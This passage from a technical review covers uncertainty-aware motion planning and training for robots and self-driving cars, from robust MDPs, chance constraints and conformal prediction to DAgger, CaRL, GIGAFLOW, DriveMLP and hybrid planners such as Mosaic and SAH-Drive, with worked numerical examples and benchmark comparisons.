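A search for planner failures will also find faults in the simulator. Hallgarten and colleagues attributed more than half of PDM-Closed's low scores on ordinary nuPlan scenarios to the simulation, even though those scenarios were not designed to make the planner fail. An optimiser that searches for low scores would probably find a larger share of failures caused by the simulator, since an object that appears out of nowhere can easily cause a collision.

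Testers can discard many false alarms by rerunning each failure in a second simulator, or by checking whether a competent baseline planner also fails. A test track is a stronger check, and a real car can safely repeat a collision there if the other traffic is virtual. This confirms that the real car would respond as the simulated one did, but not that real drivers would behave like the virtual ones.

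Limits on what counts as realistic can also hide real dangers, because the tester's model of the world determines which failures are rated most likely. In Koren and colleagues' model, pedestrians on average walk at a steady speed and ignore the car. Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing mid-block, and a test built on the same assumption would have given the Tempe crash a probability near zero. It helps if different people write the test model and the planner's model.

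A search that finds no failures proves little about the situations within its range and nothing about those outside it. Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is difficult to apply to large systems. Engineers therefore often verify a simplified model or only parts of a system, and the proof then depends on how they simplified it.

Developers can also be wrong about which reported failures are realistic. Tests with ASTAA showed that one robot's arm would accept an unlimited negative angle, which could drive it into the robot's base. The developers dismissed the input as implausible. A few weeks later, they accidentally triggered the bug on the real robot, and the arm badly damaged the expensive tool at its end.

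## Computing plans that allow for uncertainty

Searching for failures shows engineers what a finished planner gets wrong. A planner can also allow for uncertainty each time it computes a plan, usually by keeping more distance, slowing down or waiting.

Suppose a delivery robot 0.4 metres wide is on a path 3 metres wide. A pedestrian is walking towards it down the middle and may carry on straight or move to either side. The robot's centre must stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian's, and anything closer counts as a collision. When the robot is at the edge of the path, its centre is 1.3 metres from the middle, which leaves half a metre to spare if the pedestrian walks straight on. Whether that is enough depends on how the planner treats the pedestrian's next move.

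### Planning for the worst model in a set

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state and the reward for each step. An ordinary planner treats the probabilities as known and maximises the expected total reward, discounting later rewards by a factor γ per step. In a robust Markov decision process, engineers supply a set of possible probabilities, called the uncertainty set, and the planner chooses the action that does best under the worst member of the set:

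v(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′)]

Suppose that passing a pedestrian earns 10 points if they walk straight on and loses 100 if they step in front of the robot, while waiting earns 6. If the chance that the pedestrian steps in front is 2%, the expected score for passing is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, so the robot should pass. If engineers know only that the chance is between 0 and 5%, the expected score for passing is 4.5 in the worst case, so a robot that plans for the worst case waits. It would wait whenever the top of the range is above about 3.6%.

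If the true probabilities are in the set, the robot's expected reward is at least v(s), but this does not guarantee that it will avoid collisions. With a collision probability between 0 and 3%, the robot would pass, and up to three passes in a hundred could end in a collision.

The formula finds the worst case separately for each state and action, an assumption known as rectangularity. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how this assumption lets planners find the best policy efficiently with adapted versions of standard algorithms. It also makes the policy more cautious. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) compares the assumption to an adversary who picks the worst probabilities for each state and action independently.

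If the pass takes ten steps and engineers believe that the pedestrian has a 5% chance of stepping across at only one of them, but don't know which, a rectangular set has to allow 5% at every step. Its worst case therefore has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of a step across. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) addresses the same excess caution for probabilities that share a cause, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone, by modeling the shared causes directly. Grand-Clément also covers nonrectangular sets, including a type named after the saying that lightning doesn't strike twice.

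### Capping the probability of a collision

A chance constraint sets a limit on risk instead of trading it against reward. The planner looks for the cheapest path that satisfies

Pr(distance to the pedestrian ≥ 0.8 m at every step) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the largest acceptable probability of a collision. Suppose the pedestrian's sideways position at the moment of passing is normally distributed around the middle of the path, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and ignore the rest of the pass. A 5% cap requires the robot to plan for a distance of 0.8 + 1.645 × 0.3 = 1.29 metres, which just fits. A 1% cap requires 1.50 metres, so the robot has to wait.

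The risk cap has to cover the whole pass. If the planner allows a 1% risk at each of ten steps, the total can reach 10%. A safe but cautious way to keep the total within 1% is to allow only 0.1% at each step. A simple cap also counts a slow bump and a full-speed impact as equally bad, unless engineers set separate limits for them.

The guarantee holds if the planner has the right probability distribution, which it rarely does. If the standard deviation is really 0.4 metres, the path that the planner rated at 5% has an 11% risk. Even with a known distribution, the risk is hard to calculate for several people over many steps, because the calculation has to account for all their possible positions at all those steps together.

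### Keeping the true path inside a tube

The robot's own motion is uncertain too. In tube model predictive control, the planner computes an ideal path z, and a feedback rule corrects the robot's true position x back towards it:

u = v + K(x − z)

Here v is the planned command, and K determines how strongly the robot corrects a deviation. In a linear system with matrices A and B, the deviation e = x − z changes according to

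e_{k+1} = (A + BK)e_k + w_k

where w is the disturbance at each step, such as a slip of the wheels. Suppose the feedback halves any sideways deviation at each step and a disturbance never adds more than 5 centimetres. If the deviation starts within 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1 metres, it stays there. The planner therefore keeps the ideal path 0.9 metres from the pedestrian, and the true path is always at least 0.8 metres away. It also has to hold back some steering and acceleration for the corrections.

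This guarantee holds with certainty, but it requires a correct model of the robot and a hard bound on the disturbance. On a wet path where each slip can be 15 centimetres, the deviation can reach 30 centimetres. Normally distributed noise, like the noise that *Shift & Drift* adds to a car's controls, has no hard bound, so engineers have to choose a cutoff and accept a small chance that the robot leaves the tube.

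Feedback keeps the tube narrow by correcting the robot's own errors, but it can't correct the pedestrian's departures from the forecast. If the pedestrian may drift sideways at up to 0.3 metres per second, a forecast four seconds ahead can be wrong by 1.2 metres, and the robot would need to keep a distance of 2 metres. A planner that requires one fixed path to be safe against every such drift will rule out passing, even though the robot's sensors will provide much more information within a second or two.

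### Sharing the first steps between several futures

Contingency planning takes that later information into account. It is like the branching symbolic plans described earlier, but it chooses continuous motions. The planner lists a few possible futures and computes a separate path for each, with the same opening moves:

minimise Σ pᵢ · J(u_shared, uᵢ), with u_shared followed by uᵢ safe in future i, for every i

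J is the cost of a path, pᵢ is the probability of future i, u_shared contains the commands given before the robot knows which future it is in, and uᵢ contains the commands given after that. The probabilities affect only the cost, so even an unlikely future needs a safe path.

Suppose the pedestrian will either carry on or turn across the robot's path 4 metres ahead, and the robot can tell which after one second. If it brakes at 1 m/s², then at a speed of v m/s it covers v metres in that second and needs another v²/2 metres to stop. It can therefore approach at up to 2 m/s, covering 2 metres before it brakes and 2 metres while stopping. A branching planner stops the robot only if the pedestrian turns, whereas a planner without branches would have to prepare to stop every time.

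The robot has a safe path for each listed future. This keeps it safe only if the list is complete and the robot can tell in time which future is occurring. If a robot approaching at 2 m/s takes 1.5 seconds instead of one to recognise the turn, it stops a metre too far forward.

### Sizing the margin from past errors

These methods all need someone to supply numbers, such as the 5% limit on the pedestrian's behaviour or the standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Conformal prediction instead calculates a safety margin from a predictor's past errors. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built it into model predictive control and demonstrated it at a simulated intersection full of pedestrians. For our robot, a simple version works like this:

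1. Engineers record n pedestrians whom the predictor did not see in training.
2. For each one, they find the largest distance between the predicted and the actual position at any moment of the pass.
3. They sort these errors and take the k-th smallest as the margin q, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and 1 − α is the desired coverage.
4. The planner keeps the robot at least 0.8 + q metres from the pedestrian's predicted position at every step.

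With 99 errors and 90% coverage, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin. This is true for any error distribution and any predictor, though a poor predictor will produce a large margin.

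The argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. The 90% is an average over that population, so it would still hold if one pedestrian in ten were a child and the margin covered 95% of adults but only 45% of children.

Higher coverage requires much more data. For 99% coverage, k is 99, so the margin is the largest of the 99 recorded errors. For 99.9%, k is 100, which exceeds the number of recordings, so at least 999 are needed. A miss rate of one in a million needs 999,999. The collision rate may be far lower than the miss rate, because the pedestrian can leave the predicted region without hitting the robot, but the guarantee doesn't establish how much lower.

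The robot also needs a path that keeps the required distance. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) addresses the case where a planner starts with a safe path and later finds none. In its test with recorded pedestrians, tighter prediction regions contained 973 of 1,000 paths, compared with 984 for an earlier method by Lindemann and colleagues. In one example, the new planner found a safe path to the target, but a benchmark planner did not.

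### When the new pedestrians differ from the recorded ones

Conformal prediction can lose coverage when the population changes. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds this loss using the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Coverage is the probability of one such event, that the error is no larger than the margin. If the distance is 0.05, a margin with 90% coverage on the old population could fall to 85% on the new one, but no lower.

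Engineers can restore the 90% by aiming for 95% on the old population, which means using the 95th smallest error. The values in the last column of the table hold if the errors follow an exponential distribution and the 90th smallest is 0.50 metres.

| Shift in total variation | Coverage that the 90th smallest error still guarantees | Error to use for 90% coverage | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90th smallest | 0.50 m |
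| 0.02 | 88% | 92nd smallest | 0.55 m |
| 0.05 | 85% | 95th smallest | 0.65 m |
| 0.09 | 81% | 99th smallest | 1.00 m |
| 0.10 | 80% | None large enough | No finite margin |

Our robot has exactly half a metre to spare, so it can pass only if there is no shift. Allowing for a shift of just 0.02 makes it wait.

These figures assume that all the recordings come from one population and only the new pedestrian from another. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) give a more general bound that also covers data that drifts during collection. The bound allows a loss of nearly 10 points when each recording's distribution is 0.05 from the new one. To reduce the loss, they give more weight to recordings likely to resemble the new case, such as the most recent ones.

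Engineers also have to know the size of the shift, and total variation is impractical to estimate from samples alone. It can also be large when the errors barely change. If every recorded error were a whole number of centimetres and every new one were a millimetre larger, the two sets would share no values and the distance would be 1, yet one extra millimetre of margin would restore the coverage. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the chances of falling below each threshold and is often much smaller.

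### A planner that estimates the shift

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, introduced a planner in February 2026 that tries to keep this extra margin small. It first measures something observable about its surroundings, such as traffic density. A diffusion model, trained on several environments, then generates prediction errors typical of that measurement, and the planner takes its conformal margin C from those. Since the generated errors won't match the real ones exactly, it adds an allowance:

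C_rob = C + ε

Here ε is a bound on the "infinity" version of the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real errors, which is the largest distance that any value in one distribution has to move to produce the other. If no real error is more than ε larger than its generated counterpart, adding ε to the margin restores the coverage.

To get ε, the planner either uses a few real errors in the new environment to estimate the distance, or calculates a bound from how well the diffusion model removes noise from held-out data. Both methods require real data from the new environment or, if none is available, from similar environments.

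The second method's formula bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root-mean-square average of the movements, but the experiments use a correction designed for the largest movement. If 5% of the errors grow by 0.4 metres and the rest stay the same, the distance is at most 0.09 metres, so an allowance of 0.09 metres could be too small for all of that 5%. The formula also uses a constant that Rahaman and colleagues estimate from random samples, so ε is not a strict upper bound.

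They tested the planner in ORCA, a simulator of agents that avoid one another, with a robot in a two-lane corridor. One agent came towards the robot in the robot's lane, and another travelled in the other lane. Across ten test environments, they changed the agents' speeds slightly and moved their goals progressively sideways. They trained the diffusion model on five of these environments, and four of the other five lay between training environments, so the test was fairly mild.

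Both versions of the robust planner kept coverage at the 90% target in all ten environments, with almost no collisions. When the robot computed its path only once, the method of Lindemann and colleagues, which used a margin from a single environment, led to frequent collisions, and planning with generated errors but without the allowance led to some. When the robot replanned at every step, collisions fell even where coverage was poor. The results support using the allowance to maintain coverage, but much of the safety in normal operation may come from replanning.

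Rahaman and colleagues write that their planner is not overly conservative, but they give no travel times or distances, so it is unknown how much its caution slows the robot. On their desktop computer, each step took about 42 milliseconds to compute without generated errors and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 of them. They consider this feasible in real time, but the simulated robot moves in steps of an eighth of a second, so the planner could fall behind.

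### The freezing robot problem

Larger margins can stop a robot. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, named this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, even though a usable path typically exists. *Frozone* (2020) points out that a robot that halts or oscillates among pedestrians can still be involved in a collision, and proposes steering away early from places where the robot is likely to freeze.

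A robot moving through a crowd may find no safe path, because its uncertainty about each person grows with time until the predicted regions cover the whole path. Trautman and Krause argue that better forecasts would do little to solve this. Suppose three people are walking side by side towards the robot and fill the path. Even if the robot knew exactly where each would walk if it weren't there, it would find no gap. A pedestrian in the robot's place would keep walking, because the three would move closer together to make room. Trautman and Krause call this joint collision avoidance and want planners to model it.

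Their method predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. In the notation of a later paper by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, the joint probability is

p(f_R, f₁, …, f_n) = (1/Z) · ψ · p(f_R) · p(f₁) · … · p(f_n)

Each p(fᵢ) is the probability that one agent would follow path fᵢ if it ignored the others, R stands for the robot, and Z makes the total equal 1. The factor ψ lowers the probability of paths that come too close together. It is the product of the terms 1 − α · exp(−d/(2h²)) for every pair of agents at every moment, where d is the distance between the two agents, h sets the safety margin, and α sets how much closeness lowers the probability. The planner finds the most probable combination of paths, moves the robot one step along its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations. In this calculation, both the people's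 paths and the robot's can bend to make room.

Trautman and colleagues tested an extended version of the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot had to cross 6 metres of floor among customers. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative planner, and a simpler reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

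That is strong support for modelling cooperation, because the people were real and could react. But an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot for safety and probably influenced the crowd, as Trautman and colleagues acknowledge. The 488 runs also came from about 800 attempts. Cafeteria customers may make room for a slow robot more readily than drivers would for another vehicle, and a planner that wrongly assumes others will give way can crash, as happened in some of the interPlan lane changes.

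A planner that follows the most probable outcome also has no guarantee when the pedestrian doesn't move. Contingency planning is a compromise. Our robot could edge forward slowly enough that it can still stop, pass if the pedestrian makes room, and wait if they don't. It would need to recognise early enough whether the pedestrian was making room.

### When the uncertainty set is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on the real situation being among those the planner allows for. The robust planner from the start of this section allows for a 0 to 3% chance that the pedestrian steps across, so it passes, with a calculated average reward of at least 6.7. Outside a school at closing time, the chance might be 20%, and the average reward from passing would be −12. The calculation would still give at least 6.7, so it would not reveal the problem. Allowing for a larger set of situations would help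 only if engineers had thought to include the right behaviour. In the Tempe crash, for example, a wider margin around Uber's forecast of a bicycle in the next lane would not necessarily have covered a person crossing the road.

A set can also become inaccurate because using it changes how the agents around the robot behave. For example, engineers might record pedestrians near a cautious robot, find that they walk predictably, and shrink the margin. The robot then passes closer, the pedestrians start to dodge it, and the old recordings no longer describe them. Rahaman and colleagues leave this kind of shift to future work. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) recalibrates the margin repeatedly as the other agents respond, and reports success rates up to 9.6% better than those of other conformal planners in simulations with two or three agents.

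Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, adjust the margin before the robot changes its behaviour. After each batch of trials, they set

new margin ≥ measured margin + β × (largest change in the robot's commands)

where β bounds how far the pedestrian's path can move in response to a change in the commands. In their simulation, a car passed a pedestrian who moved away from it, while the predictor assumed that the pedestrian ignored the car. A fixed margin of about 0.54 metres, based on pedestrians who didn't react, had almost no coverage. Remeasuring after each batch without the β term also gave almost none at first, and coverage recovered only once the margin had settled. With the β term, coverage stayed at the 90% target and the margin settled at about 0.78 metres. The low coverage doesn't mean that the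 car kept hitting people, because a pedestrian who moves away from the car also leaves the predicted region.

A second simulation, with one drone among five others, gives some idea of how much caution limits progress. The drone started with a margin of 8 metres. The first 200 flights gave a measured margin of 1.31 metres, but a simplified form of the rule allowed the drone to shrink its margin only to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the margin was about 1 metre, and the drone's score for progress had risen from about 1.6 to 2.68. No method caused a collision here, probably because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The factor of 0.6 describes how strongly a change in the margin affects the other drones' behaviour. The proof that the margin will settle requires a value below one third, so it didn't guarantee this result.

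Both simulations start from an already safe margin. The method also assumes that people react in proportion to what the robot does. A real pedestrian might ignore a robot at 1.3 metres and jump aside at 1.2, in which case a β estimated from gentler reactions would be too small.

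## Training planners to recover from errors

A policy has to learn in advance how to respond to disturbances, whereas the planners in the previous section work out their responses while they run. Recordings of competent drivers contain few recoveries from errors, so engineers need another source of training examples.

### Asking the expert

DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues proposed alongside their linear bound, lets the policy get into trouble and asks the expert what to do there:

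1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive and record every situation it reaches. In early rounds the expert can choose some of the actions, with probability β at each step, so that a poor policy doesn't spend the whole drive in a ditch.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each recorded situation.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
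5. Go back to step 2 with a smaller β.

In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), step 4 finds

π̂_{t+1} = argmin over π of Σ ℓ(π(s), π*(s)), summed over every situation s collected so far

where π* is the expert and ℓ measures how far the policy disagrees with it.

As long as mistakes can be undone, DAgger avoids the quadratic penalty because it trains on situations the policy itself reaches, which are the ones where the linear bound's error rate is measured. DAgger keeps the old data because each new policy drives a little differently and meets new situations. Over many rounds, the policies' average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. So if one policy can match the expert on all the collected data, at least one of the trained policies makes few mistakes on its own drives.

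Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. Recorded driving data come without an expert who can label new situations. A nuPlan recording shows what the driver did from the car's actual position, but not what they would have done half a metre to the left. Hiring people to label every step of the 269,075 nuPlan scenes that CaRL trained on would require about 40 million labels per round. Collecting the situations on real roads would also mean letting a half-trained policy make mistakes in traffic.

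In simulation, a program can serve as the expert. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a DAgger-based method to train policies that drive from simulated camera images. A policy trained this way can learn the program's faults.

### Inventing the missing examples

Altering the recordings takes less effort. For example, engineers might move a car's starting position half a metre to the left and give it a new target path that rejoins the human driver's path two seconds later. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) credits *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2019) with pioneering this method for driving, and Diffusion Planner still uses it for half of its training samples. The policy learns to recover from the displacements that engineers chose, which may not match the errors it makes. The method works poorly for large displacements, because a car that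 has drifted into the next lane may have to stay there until a gap opens.

Engineers can also randomise the simulator's physics. Suppose a car can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road but only 4 m/s² on a wet one. From 10 m/s it needs 7.1 metres to stop in the dry and 12.5 in the wet, so a policy trained only on dry roads will brake too late in the rain. If the braking rate varies between training drives, the policy can learn to leave enough room for the worst case. A policy with memory could judge the surface from how the car responded the last time it braked. Randomising lighting, colours and camera angles applies the same idea to appearance.

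This training covers only the properties that engineers vary, and only within the ranges they choose. Varying road friction, for example, gives a policy no practice with delayed steering commands. The *LIBERO-Plus* results fit this limit. Training on altered scenes helped far more with moved cameras than with changed starting poses, which the new data didn't include.

Training on rare situations requires new scenes, because the CARLA simulator comes with few ready-made hazards and a policy that trained on them repeatedly would probably memorise them. *CaRL* describes a program that draws a random one-kilometre route, tries to place a hazard about every 100 metres, and discards any that fail to set up. The program can produce endless variations, but only of hazard types that someone has already written, and CaRL trained on seven. Adversarial traffic can produce new interactions between road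 users, but according to *CaRL* it can't produce roadworks, opening car doors or emergency vehicles.

More data from ordinary driving is a poor substitute for examples of rare situations. Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *SAH-Drive* that STR2, a large planner trained on a lot of data, scores 93 on the Val14 benchmark but only 46 on the rare situations in interPlan. They attribute the low score to the lack of such situations in nuPlan's data.

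### CaRL and a simple reward

A generated scene has no human drive to copy, but reinforcement learning needs only a reward. Since the policy makes its own mistakes during training, it can also learn how to get out of them. CaRL, which had the highest score in the new cities of *Shift & Drift*, uses this reward at each step:

reward = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Progress is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step. Each factor p is 1 unless the car breaks a minor rule. For example, driving 4 km/h over the limit halves the reward. Colliding or leaving the road ends the drive, and T is an additional one-point penalty for colliding or running a red light. A car that crashes halfway therefore loses one point plus the 50 points it could still have earned.

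More detailed rewards make learning easier but can teach unwanted behavior. An earlier planner called Roach earned points at every step for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Some policies learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Roach's reward also hindered larger training runs, which use more samples per update so that many simulators can run in parallel. With four times as many samples per update, the driving score in CARLA fell from 34 to 2 with Roach's reward but rose from 21 to 38 with CaRL's. CaRL's score then rose from 31 to 64 when training increased from 10 million to 300 million samples, with more samples per update.

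In the same test, the imitation planner PlanT scored about 62. It had learned from PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that scored 73 using advance information about each hazard. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no advantage in score over imitation here, although CaRL hit fewer pedestrians and did not need another planner to learn from.

On nuPlan, where scenes last 15 seconds, the CaRL policy at first drove aggressively to make quick progress. The team therefore made 60% of the reward a fixed bonus for every step the car survives. After training on 500 million samples, CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic.

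The often-quoted scores of 93.87 and 93.12 come from the tuned version, which trained on a billion samples. Its reward is a weighted sum of progress, time to collision, speed and comfort, with the same weights as nuPlan's score. A parked car gets full marks for everything except progress, so this reward brings back the kind of trade-off that CaRL's simple reward avoids. In CARLA, the tuned reward made driving worse. It works on nuPlan partly because the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed, so it can't avoid driving. *CaRL* recommends the tuned reward only for maximising the nuPlan score.

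### GIGAFLOW and self-play

GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), trains one policy that controls every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in the simulation. The surrounding traffic therefore improves along with the policy, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum. Training also varies the weight of each part of the reward. The policy receives these weights as input, so one network learns many driving styles, and engineers choose suitable weights after training.

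GIGAFLOW scored 93.8 on Val14 in reactive traffic without training on any nuPlan data. This score is better evidence of robustness than CaRL's similar one, because CaRL trained in nuPlan's simulator on recordings from the same cities. GIGAFLOW needed about a trillion samples, a thousand times as many as the tuned CaRL, though that figure counts each road user's experience separately. Its simulator produces over a million samples a second, so generating them takes about 12 days, and *CaRL* estimates that the two methods need similar amounts of compute in total.

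GIGAFLOW also reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, but in traffic controlled by copies of its own policy. Copies of one policy can settle on habits that human drivers don't share, such as both cars expecting the one on the left to go first. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *SHRED* (2026) also notes that the simulated pedestrians move according to the same equations as the vehicles.

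Independent confirmation of GIGAFLOW's result is limited. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) followed GIGAFLOW's broad approach with different software and major changes to the training, and its policies didn't reach GIGAFLOW's performance. Because so much differed, the shortfall is weak evidence about whether the original result would replicate.

### DriveMLP

DriveMLP, from October 2026, uses reinforcement learning but takes its reward from human recordings:

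reward = 0.7 · exp(−d/3m) + 0.3 · exp(−|Δv|/4)

Here d is the distance between the car and the human's recorded position at that moment, m is the distance the human travels in one step, and Δv is the difference between their speeds in m/s. A car that is one step's travel from the human's position and 2 m/s too fast scores 0.68 out of 1. The drive ends if the car crashes, leaves the road or differs too much from the human's speed.

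This provides part of DAgger's benefit without an expert to demonstrate what a human would do from a bad position. Instead, the reward depends on whether the policy's action brought the car back toward the human's path. During training, all other traffic replays its recorded movements, because the human's path might no longer be a good target if other drivers reacted to the car.

Canevaro and colleagues trained the same small network in four ways and tested it on Val14:

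| Training method | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward inferred from demonstrations | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning alternated with reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| DriveMLP's reward | 90.4 | 86.5 |

The training method matters a lot for this network, but behaviour cloning can score much higher than it does in the first row. Diffusion Planner, which also learns from recordings without driving, scores 89.9 and 82.8, so DriveMLP beats a strong imitation planner by less than 4 points.

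The same experiments suggest that closed-loop training reduces causal confusion. Adding the car's own speed, acceleration and steering to the input lowered the cloned network's score in replayed traffic from 54.9 to 53.6, but raised DriveMLP's from 78.8 to 90.4. During closed-loop training, a policy that merely continues its current motion soon drifts away from the human driver and loses reward, which discourages this shortcut.

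The largest difference appeared when Canevaro and colleagues added random noise to the steering and acceleration. Under strong noise in reactive traffic, DriveMLP's score stayed above 82, a loss of less than 5 points, while Diffusion Planner's fell by more than 40 points to nearly 40. Training with displaced starting positions evidently didn't prepare Diffusion Planner for repeated disturbances.

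The test suited DriveMLP, though, because during training it draws each action from a normal distribution and holds it for a full second, which produces errors much like the ones in the test. It did far less well in rare situations such as getting past a crash site, which a planner doesn't learn to handle by correcting small deviations. On interPlan's 80 scenarios it scored 37, compared with 25 for Diffusion Planner, 42 for PDM-Closed and 49 for the learned part of PLUTO.

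### Why the closed-loop planners do well

CaRL trains in closed loop and is rewarded for progress rather than for resembling a human. Its tuned version uses a reward close to the test score. These experiments don't vary those features one at a time, and even the tuned version changed the reward and the amount of training at the same time.

DriveMLP is the best evidence that closed-loop practice matters by itself, because its reward has no terms for comfort, speed limits or progress. Its rules against collisions and leaving the road overlap with nuPlan's score, however. Its score in reactive traffic fell from 86.5 to 79.1 without the collision rule and to 78.7 without the off-road rule. Any sensible training method would discourage collisions and leaving the road, so this overlap worries me less than copying the score's exact weights would.

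CaRL with the simple reward leads DriveMLP by only 0.9 points in replayed traffic but by 4.1 in reactive traffic. The reward may not be the reason, because CaRL had five times as many training samples, and about half of its training scenes included the benchmark's reactive cars, which DriveMLP was never trained with.

A policy trained in the same simulated traffic used for testing can also learn to exploit that traffic. The benchmark's reactive cars brake for whatever is ahead, so a policy could learn that cutting in is safe. CaRL's nuPlan training also ignores collisions while the car is stationary, because replayed vehicles sometimes drive into it. A policy could therefore learn to stop in another vehicle's path. There is no direct evidence that CaRL does either. A fairer comparison would train the same network architecture once with each reward, on the same scenes and for the same number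 of steps, then count collisions per kilometre in traffic new to both versions.

### Combining rules and learned planners

A system can also recover from a planner's bad choice by having a second planner ready. Mosaic, which Le Large and colleagues introduced in April 2026, runs PDM-Closed alongside a hybrid version of FlowDrive, a planner that learned from recordings. At every step it rejects any path that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming other road users keep their speed and heading. It then scores the remaining paths for safety, progress and comfort and follows the best. If it rejects every path, the car brakes at 8 m/s², about twice as hard as either planner's original emergency stop.

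Le Large and colleagues separated the effect of this check from the effect of having two planners, using the 1,118 Val14 scenarios in reactive traffic:

| Configuration | Score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original | 92.2 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive, original | 93.0 | 25 | 32 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's check | 92.4 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive with Mosaic's check | 93.4 | 15 | 23 |
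| Both planners, no check | 92.8 | 40 | 38 |
| Both planners with the check (Mosaic) | 94.2 | 16 | 17 |

The stricter check and harder braking reduced collisions; the second planner didn't. The choice of paths reduced the number of scenarios in which the car failed outright. nuPlan's collision count excludes crashes in which the car is hit from behind, so it can't show whether the harder braking would cause them. Le Large and colleagues attribute ten of the remaining 16 collisions to faults in the benchmark, such as scenes that begin with an unavoidable crash.

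On interPlan, Mosaic scored 54, compared with 43 for PDM-Closed and 44 for FlowDrive. At roadworks it scored 18, the same as each of its two planners alone, because choosing between two unsuitable paths doesn't help. At crash sites it scored 30, although each planner alone scored 0, presumably because switching between them sometimes brought the car to a position from which one of them could continue. It also did better than either planner with jaywalkers, but some of that gain may come from the stronger brakes.

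SAH-Drive uses PDM-Closed for routine driving and a diffusion model for difficult situations. It scores the best path from each planner as excellent, ordinary or poor. If only one path is poor, it uses the other. If both are poor, it uses the diffusion model, which is more likely to find a way around an obstacle. Otherwise, it chooses based on a running record of each planner's performance. It returns to PDM-Closed once that planner has scored well several times in a row. SAH-Drive used the diffusion model 7% of the time in one ordinary scene and 43% of the time in an overtaking scene.

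| Planner | Val14, replayed traffic | Val14, reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 92 | 42 |
| DriveMLP | 90 | 87 | 37 |
| Mosaic | 96 | 94 | 54 |
| SAH-Drive | 89 | 90 | 64 |

SAH-Drive scores a few points lower on ordinary driving but much higher in rare situations. It scored 78 for overtaking a parked car and 72 at roadworks, compared with 9 and 18 for PDM-Closed. With jaywalkers it scored 47, one point less than PDM-Closed. Switching itself contributed little on interPlan, since the diffusion model scored 62 without it. The gain comes mainly from having more paths to choose from, as it did for the rule-based planner RAD.

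SAH-Drive can also be slow. Fan and colleagues measured up to about a second for a single planning step, against a tenth of a second for PDM-Closed. A car at 10 m/s covers 10 metres in that second. However, the slow steps were rare enough that the two planners had similar total computing times in the study's two examples.

### Evidence from physical vehicles

All of these driving scores come from simulation. *CaRL* leaves transfer to real cars to future work, and Canevaro and colleagues write that such planners, which take lists of objects as input, have not yet fully transferred to real cars. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* lists deployment in Tartu, Estonia, as a longer-term goal. Kendall and colleagues did train a real car with reinforcement learning in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2019), but only to follow an empty lane.

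Policies trained in simulation already fly real racing drones and control walking robots. Those machines mostly have to cope with physics, which engineers can measure and randomise, but a car also has to cope with other drivers' reactions, which are much harder to simulate. A reasonable next step would be to disturb the steering of a real car on a closed track with virtual traffic, like the one Feng and colleagues used, and see whether DriveMLP's corrections still work with real tyres and delays.

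## Monitors, fallback manoeuvres and remote help

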